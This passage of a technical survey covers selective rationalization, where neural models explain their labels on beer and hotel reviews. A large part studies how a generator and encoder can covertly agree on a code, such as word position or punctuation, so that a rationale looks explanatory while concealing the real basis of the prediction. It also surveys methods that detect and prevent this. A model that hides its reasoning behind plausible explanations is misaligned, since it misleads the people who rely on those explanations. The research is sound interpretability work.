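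In 2019, Chang and colleagues trained the 2016 design on hotel reviews and tested it against the students' highlights. Bao and colleagues ran the design only on beer reviews. They used the same highlights to train a hotel classifier.

The table gives the results from *FR*, which Liu and colleagues copied into their 2025 paper, and the F1 scores from Chang and colleagues. All the models selected between 8% and 11% of the words.

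| Aspect | Training reviews | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 14,472 | 97.5% | 46.2% | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.6% |
| Service | 101,484 | 97.5% | 34.2% | 32.9% | 33.5% | 39.1% |
| Cleanliness | 150,098 | 96.0% | 29.1% | 34.6% | 31.6% | 33.0% |

For cleanliness, the model predicted the right label for 192 of the 200 reviews, but the students had marked less than a third of the words it selected. Unlike the annotated beer reviews, these are about half positive and half negative, so a model could not achieve high accuracy by always predicting the same label. The rationales were still better than random selections, which would have a precision of about 9% for location and cleanliness and 12% for service.

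More training data does not seem to help. Cleanliness has ten times as many training reviews as location but the lowest F1. Its low score is consistent across runs. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports an average F1 of 35.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, even though the model could select 15% of the words.

One likely reason is that guests who like a hotel tend to praise everything about it, so the encoder can predict the cleanliness label from remarks about the breakfast. Lei and colleagues had selected beer reviews in which one aspect's rating was hard to guess from the others, but Bao and colleagues describe no such step for hotels. *FR* gives an example from its own model, a variant of the 2016 design. For a positive review, the model selected words about breakfast and friendly staff as the rationale for the cleanliness label, while the students had marked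 a comment about a comfortable stay.

### What readers could tell from the rationales

Chang and colleagues also ran their Mechanical Turk test on the rationales the 2016 design extracted from hotel reviews, using 100 reviews per aspect. A worker guessing at random would get both the aspect and the sentiment right 17% of the time.

| Aspect | Sentiment right | Aspect right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
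| Location | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| Service | 87% | 81% | 71% |
| Cleanliness | 88% | 42% | 40% |

Workers nearly always knew whether a cleanliness rating was positive, but they named the aspect hardly more often than the 33% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the model selecting general praise or complaints, or remarks about other aspects. If each review had one reader, each figure in the table has a margin of error of up to ten points either way. The difference between location and service could then be due to chance, but the gap between those two and cleanliness is too large for that.

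For location and service, the rationales were more useful to readers than their F1 scores would suggest. On the beer reviews, workers got both answers right 54% of the time for appearance, 57% for aroma and 50% for palate, although the F1 scores for appearance and aroma were higher than those for any hotel aspect. A hotel review may mention helpful staff several times. If the model selects a mention that the students didn't mark, that counts as a mistake, but a reader can still learn that the service was good.

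The test may also have been harder than necessary. The same workers judged other rationales that a model had selected to suggest the wrong rating, and the instructions warned them about this. One example was "This is not bad" with "not" blocked out. A worker who took the warning seriously might have distrusted a rationale that wasn't selected to mislead.

### Replacing the recurrent networks with BERT

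The models described so far were trained on reviews almost from scratch. BERT, a network Google released in 2018, comes already trained on a large amount of general text, and its base version has 110 million weights. Researchers adapt it to a new task by training it a little further. Because of its earlier training, one would expect a generator based on BERT to choose better words.

The 2016 design selected worse rationales with BERT than with GRUs. Liu and colleagues list F1 scores of 20.0% for appearance, 27.6% for aroma and 22.8% for palate with BERT, compared with 48.8%, 63.7% and 58.7% with GRUs, when about 10% of the words are selected. They took the BERT scores from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) instead of running the experiment themselves. *Breaking Free from MMI* cites the same source but gives 25.2% for appearance and 32.0% for aroma. Neither paper explains the difference,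 but the BERT scores are low in both.

Other models built on the 2016 design have the same problem. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) lists F1 scores for two that used BERT. They scored 20.5% and 28.6% on beer appearance, and 23.5% and 19.5% on hotel cleanliness. Both that paper and *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) call training large models within this framework a significant challenge.

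Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated why the 2016 design does worse with BERT in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. In their comparison for aroma, the design had an F1 of 41.8% with a one-layer GRU, 44.9% with three layers and 32.0% with BERT. F1 rose with the larger GRU, so size alone doesn't explain the drop with BERT.

Their explanation is that BERT makes the words of a text too similar to each other. It has 12 layers, and in each one the vector for every word takes in information from all the other words. By the last layer, the vectors may have much the same content. To measure this, Yuan and colleagues add up how much each entry of the vectors varies across the words of a text:

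$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \Sigma_{ii}$$

Here $p$ is the number of entries in a vector and $\Sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of entry $i$. Two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total variance of 1, while (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a total of 0.04. On hotel reviews, the total was much smaller in the last layer than in the others for BERT and two related models. The generator applies the same weights to every word's vector to compute that word's selection probability, so words with similar vectors get similar probabilities. This makes it hard for the generator to select "spotless" without also selecting "the".

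Two further experiments are consistent with this explanation. In the first, Yuan and colleagues trained a GRU and a BERT classifier on one aspect of the beer reviews until they were equally good at it, then tested them on the other two aspects. BERT did better, which suggests that it learned more of what the aspects have in common and would more readily base a prediction on a remark about the wrong one. The second experiment counted reviews where the model predicted the right aroma label after selecting at most 20% of the annotated words, with at least 30% of its selection being punctuation or words such as articles and prepositions. Such reviews made up 48% of the test set with BERT, a much higher share than with a GRU.

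This doesn't prove that similar vectors cause the low scores. Yuan and colleagues got better rationales from a model whose generator uses only BERT's earlier layers, but that model also differs from the 2016 design in other ways. Poor tuning is another possible cause. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* first reported poor results for FR with BERT, then found that FR could do relatively well with a lower learning rate or less training. *Breaking Free from MMI* also notes that some methods become very sensitive to their settings with BERT. Its own method, which changes what the generator is trained to maximise, reached F1 scores of 49.9% for appearance and 57.6% for aroma with BERT, so a generator can work with BERT.

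### A comparison with a language model

A chatbot can also quote the words that support a label. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. In one version, they showed it one positive and one negative review with their rationales and asked it about new reviews. In the other, they trained it further on the labels, without marked rationales. They compared it with their own improved models, but their results also allow a comparison with the 2016 design. The table shows F1 scores, with the 2016 design selecting about 10% of the words.

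| Aspect | 2016 design with GRUs | Llama, trained on labels | Llama, shown two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8% | 60.2% | 15.7% |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7% | 59.8% | 20.6% |
| Beer: palate | 58.7% | 50.4% | 16.4% |
| Hotel: location | 47.1% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| Hotel: service | 33.5% | 53.3% | 48.3% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6% | 39.9% | 41.1% |

On beer reviews, the 2016 design was better than the further-trained Llama for two of the three aspects. On hotel reviews, Llama was clearly better for service and cleanliness, even when given only two examples. For service, the further-trained version had higher precision (77.3% against 34.2%) and recall (40.6% against 32.9%) than the 2016 design.

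Liu and colleagues did not limit how much Llama could quote, because language models are bad at counting words. The share of words it selected can be estimated from its precision and recall, since the share of annotated words is known. By this estimate, the further-trained version selected only 5% to 6% of the words in hotel reviews but about 9% to 11% in beer reviews, which makes the beer comparison reasonably fair.

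The very low beer scores in the last column probably reflect a problem with the set-up. Llama's precision there was between 13% and 18%, about the same as for random words, although finding a remark about a beer's colour should be no harder than finding one about a hotel's staff. In one example, the researchers asked about a beer's appearance, but Llama's response described the review's positive tone and quoted phrases such as "overall, a good beer". They used another language model, GPT-3.5, to extract the quotations from responses like this. The further-trained version also had trouble with the format. For two of the hotel aspects, about half of its responses lacked a positive or negative label, so the researchers reported no accuracy for it.

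Larger or more recent language models might do much better than this one. But a language model reads the entire review before it answers, so even if it quotes exactly the words people marked, its label may depend on other words.

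## Can the two networks agree on a code instead of an explanation?

The encoder receives only the selected words, so it cannot use the content of any other word. Suppose a reviewer praises a beer's colour and complains about its smell, and the mask selects only the phrase about the colour. We could replace the complaint with more praise or with unrelated text, and the encoder would make the same prediction as long as the mask stayed the same. Attention lacks this property, which Yu and colleagues call "certification of exclusion".

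The guarantee holds only while the mask stays the same. With $z(x)$ for the mask that the generator produces from the text $x$, the model's prediction is

$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{enc}(z(x), x)$$

The encoder receives only the selected words, but the generator receives the whole text. Rewriting the complaint could therefore change the mask, which could change the prediction. Yu and colleagues write that unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction, which is true of the encoder but not of the two networks together.

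The choice of mask can carry information about words that the encoder never receives. To pass on a yes-or-no label, the generator needs only two kinds of selection that the encoder can distinguish. Far more are available, since even a single 14-word phrase can start at 132 places in a 145-word review.

### A perfect prediction from one word

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a simple example. Suppose the text always determines the label, and the generator has learned to predict the label from it. The generator selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The encoder can then predict every label correctly by recognising whether it has received a first word or a last word, even though the word itself doesn't explain the label.

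The 2016 training objective would favour this arrangement. With the middle values of the two penalties, selecting the first or last word of a review adds 0.0009 to the objective, for one word and one switch, while selecting the phrase "ridiculously clear with tons of carbonation" adds 0.0030. If both lead to the same prediction, the single word gives the lower total.

The paper calls this failure *degeneration*. The generator selects uninformative features, such as punctuation or a word's position, and its choice signals the label to the encoder. A degenerate rationale can meet both requirements set by Lei and colleagues, because it can be short and also sufficient in the formal sense that the label is as predictable from it as from the whole text.

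A code based on position works only if the encoder can tell where in the review a selected word was. It can in later versions that replace unselected words with zeros. The 2016 design deletes unselected words, so the generator would have to select different words for different labels, such as a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a code can be the best solution to joint training. Their theorem assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many input features as labels, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature per example, whose position encodes the label. The theorem applies to models that keep positions visible, so it doesn't directly cover a model that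 deletes words.

Jethani and colleagues also found such a code in practice when they trained L2X, a two-network method, on images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one of the 784 pixels in each image, and its second network identified the digit from that pixel 96.0% of the time. A network that read the whole image reached 97.8%. They then gave the same single pixels to a separate network that had learned from random selections of pixels, and it reached only 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The pixel itself contained almost no information about the digit, so nearly all of L2X's accuracy came from the choice of pixel.

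### Colour words and "no"

For text, the evidence is less clear. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment meant to make the 2016 design degenerate. The experiment used the extracts that discuss only a beer's appearance, and discouraged rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. One negative extract describes a cloudy, "washed out yellow" beer that looks like swamp water and has "no head, no lacing". The model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". From a positive extract that praises a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only "dark-brown/black color".

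The paper suggests that the generator had divided up the colour words. Most remarks about appearance begin with a colour, so the generator can nearly always select a colour word, and the encoder could learn to treat some colours as positive and others as negative. The model classified 76.4% of the development reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for an encoder that read the full extracts.

This is suggestive, but colour may be a real clue. If reviewers tend to prefer the look of dark beers, "dark-brown" is a weak reason for a high rating rather than an arbitrary signal. The paper shows only two examples and doesn't count how often such selections occur. *FR* gives a clearer example. In a review complaining that "stale cereal grains dominate" a beer's aroma, the 2016 design selected a single hyphen and correctly predicted a negative label.

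*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* argues that such codes should be less common when the model predicts a rating, as in the original beer experiments. Two kinds of selection are enough to encode a yes-or-no label, but the encoder would need many more to distinguish a rating of 0.7 from 0.8 or 0.9.

### More accurate and less informative

The same paper introduces an *introspective generator*, which first predicts the label from the full text and then selects words using both the text and the predicted label. This was meant to help the generator find words that support a particular label. When the generator selected 10% of the words from full beer reviews, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, almost matching that of an encoder that read every word.

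However, precision fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. An ordinary generator learns about the label only indirectly, through the encoder's errors. The introspective generator starts with a good prediction of the label, so it can reduce the encoder's error most easily by encoding that prediction in the selection.

The results on the appearance extracts are stronger evidence of a code. Given an average of about eight words chosen by the introspective generator, the encoder was right 87.0% of the time, nearly as often as with the full text. A second network, trained on the words left over, was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when the removed words were chosen at random. Removing the generator's rationales therefore took less useful information out of the text than removing random words did.

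### How selection creates a correlation

A full stop doesn't indicate whether a review is positive, because nearly every review contains one. But suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain both full stops and commas, and the generator selects a full stop from 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. Now 80% of the full-stop rationales come from positive reviews, so the encoder can learn to treat a full stop as a sign that a review is positive.

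Liu and colleagues describe this in terms of conditional probabilities. With $T$ for an uninformative pattern, $Y$ for the label and $g$ for a particular generator,

$$P(Y \mid T) = P(Y) \quad\text{but possibly}\quad P(Y \mid T, g) \neq P(Y)$$

The left-hand equation describes the reviews, and the right-hand inequality describes what the encoder receives. Training can then strengthen the correlation, because once the encoder treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the generator lowers the error by selecting them from positive reviews even more consistently. A small chance imbalance early in training could grow into a code this way.

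In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested how easily an encoder learns from uninformative selections. They left prediction accuracy out of the generator's objective, training it only to satisfy the constraints on length and contiguity, so it selected about 10% of each review regardless of the label. They then trained an encoder to predict the aroma label from these selections. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of an encoder trained on full reviews.

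The selected words might have contained enough opinion to justify the 95% accuracy. To check, the researchers gave the same words to the encoder that had learned from full reviews, and its accuracy was only about 58%. This probably understates how informative the words were, because that encoder had never been trained on scattered fragments. In the earlier test on appearance, an encoder trained on a random 10% of the words was right 65.7% of the time, which is still far below 95%.

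The encoder trained on the random selections also did poorly on the validation reviews. This suggests it had mostly memorised its training data, since 14 words are usually enough to tell apart the roughly 30,000 training reviews. The generator had no information about the labels in this experiment, so the two networks couldn't have developed a code together. The experiment shows that an encoder can reach a low training error on almost any selection, so the generator may get little pressure to find better words.

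Validation accuracy revealed the problem here because patterns memorised from the training reviews don't apply to new ones. It wouldn't reveal a true code, because a generator that can classify new reviews can also select the first or last word of each one to signal its class, and the encoder will be just as accurate as before. L2X, for example, was 96.0% accurate on images it had not been trained on.

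### Should the rationale count as the explanation?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. They looked for signs of this in the 2016 design by training another network to guess the model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. It was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four possible topics, where guessing would give 25%. On a task about medical evidence, it did no better than chance.

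Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict the decision from the rationale's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On film reviews, these features gave 57.8% accuracy when taken from the rationale and 51.2% when taken from the full text. They note that neither test proves that the encoder uses such signals. Reviewers may put praise and criticism in different places, so the position of a genuine rationale could also help predict the label.

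A second problem is that the selected words can all be sensible reasons for the label without being the generator's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but adds that the reviewer was "disappointed" by its length. Suppose the generator classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but has learned from human rationales to select words like "disappointed". The encoder then predicts a negative label from "disappointed", and a reader can't tell that "Iran" mattered.

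The 2016 design doesn't learn from human rationales, so that incentive is absent. But training can still favor leaving out words that only the generator needs. In a beer review with headings, "smell:" may determine whether the generator should select the "very nice" that follows. The encoder doesn't need the heading once the generator has used it. Jethani and colleagues prove that for data where one feature determines which other features matter, the best solution to joint training leaves that feature out. In their tests on artificial data, three jointly trained models selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it affected every label.

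According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a reader might take a rationale as a summary the model made before its decision, or as evidence it gathered afterwards. Joint training doesn't guarantee that the rationale is either one. Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the prediction from the full text first, then searching for words from which the same model makes the same prediction. This makes clear that the words are supporting evidence, but it gives up the exclusion guarantee, because the original prediction can depend on anything in the text.

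In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a model in which an ordinary classifier reads the whole text, and the generator selects the first word if the classifier's answer is positive or the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier then recovers the answer by counting the words. The rationale is the only input to the final prediction, but the first classifier makes the actual decision, and it is as hard to interpret as any other neural network. They conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the generator selected it.

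Zheng and colleagues trained the 2016 design and the model by Bastings and colleagues on sentences from film reviews, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". In a check of 100 replacements, people judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged. Zheng and colleagues counted only cases where the model's prediction also stayed the same. The rationale still changed after about 23% of replacements with the 2016 design and 34% with the other model.

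For the 2016 design, 78% of the changes were at the replaced word. For the other model, over 70% were at other words, often five or more words away. Graduate students with experience in machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to pick the model's actual selection from each pair of alternatives. They were right 45 times out of 80, and guessing would give about 40.

These results show that the generator's behaviour is hard to predict. They are not evidence of a code, because a small change might also make a generator switch between two equally good phrases. Zheng and colleagues construct a code, which shows that one is possible, but their experiments don't test whether ordinary training produces one.

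### Making the leftover words less useful

The code that uses the first or last word leaves all the real evidence in the rest of the review, so *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a *complement predictor*, a third network trained to predict the label from the unselected words. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) had independently used a similar opponent in detecting personal attacks in social media posts, to include all the relevant words in an explanation.

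With $\mathcal{L}_e$ for the encoder's loss and $\mathcal{L}_c$ for the complement predictor's, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_g \max\{\mathcal{L}_e - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\ 0\} + \text{penalties for length and contiguity}$$

The second term is zero if the complement predictor's loss is higher than the encoder's by at least the margin $h$. Suppose $h$ is 0.5 and the encoder's loss is 0.1. If the rationale is a code, the complement predictor still has nearly the whole review and might also have a loss of 0.1, so the term inside the brackets is 0.5. If the rationale contains all the real evidence, the complement predictor can only guess, so its loss is about 0.69 and the second term is zero.

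The paper proves that any way of selecting words that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of this objective. The proof assumes that both predictors are powerful enough to extract all the available information about the label, and that such a selection exists. A review that repeats the same opinion more often than the length limit allows may not have one. The theorem also does not show that training will find the optimum. The researchers replaced the two predictors' losses with their accuracies to make training more stable, so the model did not optimise exactly the objective in the theorem.

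Zheng and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The generator could select all the real evidence and also include the first one or two words of the text as a code. The remaining words would contain nothing useful to the complement predictor, while the encoder could predict the label from the code alone. If this rationale fits within the length limit, it meets all three conditions and is therefore also a global optimum. The evidence would also make the rationale look more reasonable to a reader, which would help hide the code.

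The table shows the results for appearance on full beer reviews. Accuracy and precision are for models that select 10% of the words, and recall is for models that select 20%.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| 2016 design with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Introspective generator | 87.1% | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Introspective generator with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 79.4% |

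The complement predictor helped the introspective generator most, as one would expect if that model had relied on a code. For the 2016 design, recall rose by about five points but precision hardly changed. On the appearance extracts, adding the predictor lowered the accuracy of a network trained on the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6% for the introspective model, but only from 74.6% to 73.2% for the 2016 design. Even with the complement predictor, people reading the extracts with the introspective model's rationales masked could still guess the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, so some evidence remained outside the rationales.

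Adding the complement predictor to the 2016 design did not consistently help in a later comparison by Yu and colleagues. On beer reviews, F1 fell from 72.8 to 68.2 for appearance and from 51.0 to 50.3 for palate, but rose from 65.9 to 66.7 for aroma. The predictor helped more on film reviews, where F1 rose from 24.1 to 28.0. People had marked several separate phrases in each film review, so the generator had more evidence to miss.

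### Training the encoder to ignore arbitrary cues

Liu and colleagues target the code itself by adding an *attacker*, a network that selects words from a review to make the encoder predict the wrong label. If the encoder treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. This doesn't work on a thoroughly negative review when the encoder responds only to real praise, because the review contains none.

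For two labels, with $z_A$ for the attacker's selection and $H_c$ for the prediction loss (cross-entropy), the attacker minimises

$$H_c(1-Y,\ \mathrm{enc}(z_A, x))$$

and the encoder minimises its usual loss plus

$$H_c([0.5,\ 0.5],\ \mathrm{enc}(z_A, x))$$

The extra term trains the encoder to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's words. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks.

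With 10% of the words selected, F1 for appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Some of this gain came from the new model selecting slightly more words, but at the old selection rate and the new precision, F1 would still have been about 55. F1 also rose in the other eight beer comparisons and for all three hotel aspects, with the largest gain for hotel service (from 33.5 to 47.1). The results come from a single random seed, but such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

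The researchers also trained an attacker against the 2016 design without using its selections to correct the encoder. It usually reversed the prediction. With the correction, its success rate fell to about 50%. This is good evidence that the original encoder responded to words that also appear in reviews with the opposite label. It doesn't show that all those words were meaningless, because the attacker could have selected real criticism from a mostly positive review.

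Mixed reviews also pose a problem for the method, since the encoder might learn to ignore real opinions. Liu and colleagues answer this with a calculation. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews that contain a particular piece of praise, and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the generator always selects it from the former and the attacker always selects it from the latter, the encoder's probability for the positive label settles at

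$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2P_1 + 2P_2}$$

They assume that real praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so this probability is never below 0.75. But the same formula applies to a full stop. If every review contains one, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both 1, and the encoder still gives the positive label a probability of 0.75. The code would still produce correct predictions, but with a loss of about 0.29 per review instead of nearly zero. Praise that appears only in positive reviews would avoid this extra loss. Training with the attacker therefore favors real evidence but doesn't make a code impossible.

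### One network to read both texts

In *FR*, the generator and the encoder share a single recurrent network, and there is no opponent. The network reads the full text to select words, then reads the selected words to make the prediction. Only the small output layers are separate. Because the shared network has to process complete reviews as well as rationales, it should be harder for the encoder to specialise in poor selections the generator makes early in training.

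The paper offers a proof that this prevents degeneration. It calls a word uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probability of the label unchanged. It argues that, in a perfectly trained model, adding such a word shouldn't affect the prediction, the selection of the other words or the network's states for those words. The shared network must therefore pass over uninformative words without changing its state. Any two rationales containing only such words would then lead to the same prediction, so they could not encode different labels.

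The argument has a gap even for a perfectly trained model. The generator's output layer turns a long vector into a single selection probability, and many different vectors can give the same probability, so equal selections don't imply equal states. The theorem also covers only rationales with no informative words, so it doesn't rule out rationales that combine real evidence with a code, as Zheng and colleagues describe. The paper's analysis is explicitly limited to idealised models.

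The experiments are more persuasive because in one of them the researchers deliberately planted a code. Before joint training, they trained the generator to select or skip a review's first word depending on the review's palate label. They stopped once the choice matched the label often enough, then trained the whole model as usual.

| How often the planted code matched the label | F1, 2016 design | F1, shared network | Accuracy, 2016 design | Accuracy, shared network |
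|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62–63% | 43.9 | 59.6 | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| 66–67% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| 71% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| 76% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 87.6% | 84.8% |

Without a planted code, the 2016 design had an F1 of 65.5 and an accuracy of 90.0%. With the strongest code, F1 collapsed while accuracy fell by less than three points. The shared network recovered much better, but its F1 also fell, from 67.0 to 51.0. The experiment shows that joint training can preserve an existing code, but it does not measure how often one develops from an ordinary starting point.

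With ordinary training, sharing the network raised F1 from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma. When Liu and colleagues compared the two designs at a selection rate of about 10%, sharing raised F1 only from 48.8 to 50.8 for appearance and from 63.7 to 64.2 for aroma. Adding the attacker to the shared network raised these scores to 57.7 and 66.9, which suggests that sharing alone had not removed all the arbitrary cues.

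### Training the encoder separately

A code works only if the encoder has learned to interpret it. Jethani and colleagues prevent that learning by training the encoder only on random selections, so the generator's choices never affect the encoder's weights. The generator learns to select features that help this encoder. On the handwritten digits, their model was 93.8% accurate. The separate network was 86.7% accurate on the same selections, compared with 11.4% on L2X's. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four models on 50 chest X-rays, giving this model an average rank of 1.08 and L2X an average of 3.57.

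They didn't test the method on text, where it would need some changes. Their random masks include each feature with a probability of one half. In a 145-word review, such a mask would practically never contain as few as 14 words, so the encoder would get almost no training on short rationales.

Even an encoder that reads every selected word correctly can't reveal how the generator made its choice. Zheng and colleagues describe a generator that classifies the whole text first, then selects the three most positive or most negative words to match its prediction. If it classified a film as bad because of the word "Iran", it could still select "disappointed", and a separately trained encoder would correctly read that word as negative.

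## Does training for accuracy lead to the right words?

Even if the two networks use no code and the encoder predicts the label well from the ordinary meaning of the selected words, those words can still be the wrong ones. Training rewards the generator for selecting words that predict the label, and a word can predict the label without being the reason for it.

### What the loss rewards

Most later versions of the design classify texts and train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the correct label. With $R$ for the rationale and $Y$ for the label, *Breaking Free from MMI* splits the average loss into two parts:

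$$H_c = H(Y \mid R) + D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid R)\ \|\ P_{\mathrm{enc}}(Y \mid R)\big)$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the selected words. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when the encoder is perfect. At that point, only a better choice of words can lower the loss.

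The *mutual information* between the words and the label is the amount by which the words reduce our uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y; R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

The data fix $H(Y)$, so the words that minimise the loss are the ones with the most mutual information. Researchers call this the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. If half the reviews are positive, the label has one bit of uncertainty. A phrase that matches the label 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. (The total also includes any information that the generator's own choices create, such as a code.)

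The 2016 beer model predicts ratings and trains on squared error, so this derivation applies to it only by analogy. The best encoder would predict the average rating of all reviews with the same selected words, and the remaining loss would be the variance of those ratings. The best generator would then select the words that leave the least variance.

### Praise for one aspect predicts another

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* explains the correlation between aspects by a common cause, such as the brand. A reputable brewery tends to make beers that both taste and smell good. In the paper's worked example, half the beers come from reputable brands. The remarks about taste match the brand's reputation 90% of the time, and so do the remarks about smell. The smell label matches the remarks about smell 90% of the time. If a reviewer praises the taste, the probabilities are

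$$P(\text{praise for smell}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

$$P(\text{positive smell label}) = 0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756$$

A model could therefore predict the smell label correctly about three-quarters of the time without using any remarks about smell. The smell remarks are still the better choice here, because they provide 0.53 bits of information, against 0.20 for the taste remarks. But a generator that starts by selecting useless words can lower the loss by moving towards either kind of remark. If it reaches the taste remarks first, the encoder adapts to them, and each network can then keep the other from switching to the smell remarks.

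In other cases, the right words predict the label no better than other words do. *Invariant Rationalization* constructs an example in which the remarks about smell, the remarks about palate and the overall verdict each match the smell label 90% of the time. Selecting the remarks about smell then scores no better on the training objective than selecting either of the others.

The wrong words may even predict the label better than the right ones. In one review from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, a reviewer in a smoky bar can smell only "a malty cherry whiff", but adds that the beer "felt very smooth and went down very easily". The 2016 design selected only remarks about palate to explain the positive aroma label. It is hard to tell from the cherry whiff whether the reviewer liked the smell, so the palate remarks may well be the stronger evidence for the label.

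### Training on the original reviews

Lei and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that a model trained on the full collection "can be confused due to such strong correlation", so they trained on the decorrelated subsets, where praise for one aspect is less predictive of the rating of another.

They did not report results without this step, but later papers did, with conflicting results. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, reran the 2016 design on the original collection. The table compares the precision they found with an earlier result for the same collection, listed in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, and with results from training on the most correlated half of the reviews and on the decorrelated subsets.

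| Training reviews | Amount selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most correlated half | 10 words | 13.5% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| Original collection, earlier result | 10% | 32.4% | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| Original collection, 2024 rerun | 9–11% | 79.2% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Decorrelated subsets | 9–10% | 69.3% | 81.3% | 68.6% |

As expected, precision for aroma and palate was lower on the original collection than on the decorrelated subsets. But for appearance, precision in the 2024 rerun was higher on the original collection. The two middle rows differ by up to 47 points on the same collection, so the training set-up evidently matters at least as much as the correlation.

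The rerun was also unstable for aroma. Precision averaged 61.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points, as would happen if four runs reached about 74% and one reached 8%. When the model could select about 20% of the words, the mean was the same but the standard deviation was 2.3 points. This suggests that correlated aspects don't always mislead the generator, but that an unlucky run can select mostly the wrong words.

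### Looking for words that work everywhere

*Invariant Rationalization* keeps the mutual-information objective and adds a condition. It divides the training reviews into groups called *environments*, such as reviews of different brands, that differ in how often reviewers praise each aspect. Remarks about smell should relate to the smell label in the same way in every environment, while the relation between other remarks and the smell label should vary.

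In the paper's example, reviewers praise the smell of half the beers in one environment and 60% in another. In both environments, 90% of the beers praised for their smell have a positive smell label. Among beers with a favourable overall verdict, the share with a positive smell label rises from 90% in the first environment to 92.6% in the second. Among those with an unfavourable verdict, the share with a negative smell label falls from 90% to 86.7%. These small shifts are enough to distinguish overall verdicts from remarks about smell.

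With $E$ for the environment, the condition is

$$H(Y \mid R, E) = H(Y \mid R)$$

In other words, once we know the rationale, knowing the environment doesn't help to predict the label. To train for this, the researchers add a second encoder that receives the rationale and the identity of the environment. With $\mathcal{L}_e$ for the ordinary encoder's loss and $\mathcal{L}_{env}$ for that of the environment-aware one, the generator can minimise

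$$\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda \max\{\mathcal{L}_e - \mathcal{L}_{env},\ 0\}$$

subject to limits on length and contiguity. If the environment-aware encoder predicts better, the meaning of the selected words must depend on the environment, and the generator incurs a penalty. Under the paper's assumptions about how the remarks and labels arise, the words that cause the label also give the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment.

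The researchers first tested the method by planting a false clue in film reviews. They added a comma or a full stop at the start, and the choice of mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, they reversed the pattern, so the mark matched only 10% or 30% of the time. The 2016 design included the planted mark in 78% of its test rationales and was 72.3% accurate. The new model never selected it and was 87.1% accurate. The 2016 encoder must also have used real evidence, because the mark alone would have made it only about 20% accurate.

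The researchers sorted the beer reviews by how well the ratings of the other aspects predicted the target rating. The most predictable quarter became one environment and the next quarter the other. They took 5,000 reviews from each, half positive and half negative. The table shows precision for the 2016 design, the 2016 design with a complement predictor, and the new model.

| Aspect | Words selected | 2016 design | With complement predictor | With environment-aware encoder |
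|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 13.5% | 15.8% | 49.5% |
| Appearance | 20 | 13.5% | 15.6% | 58.0% |
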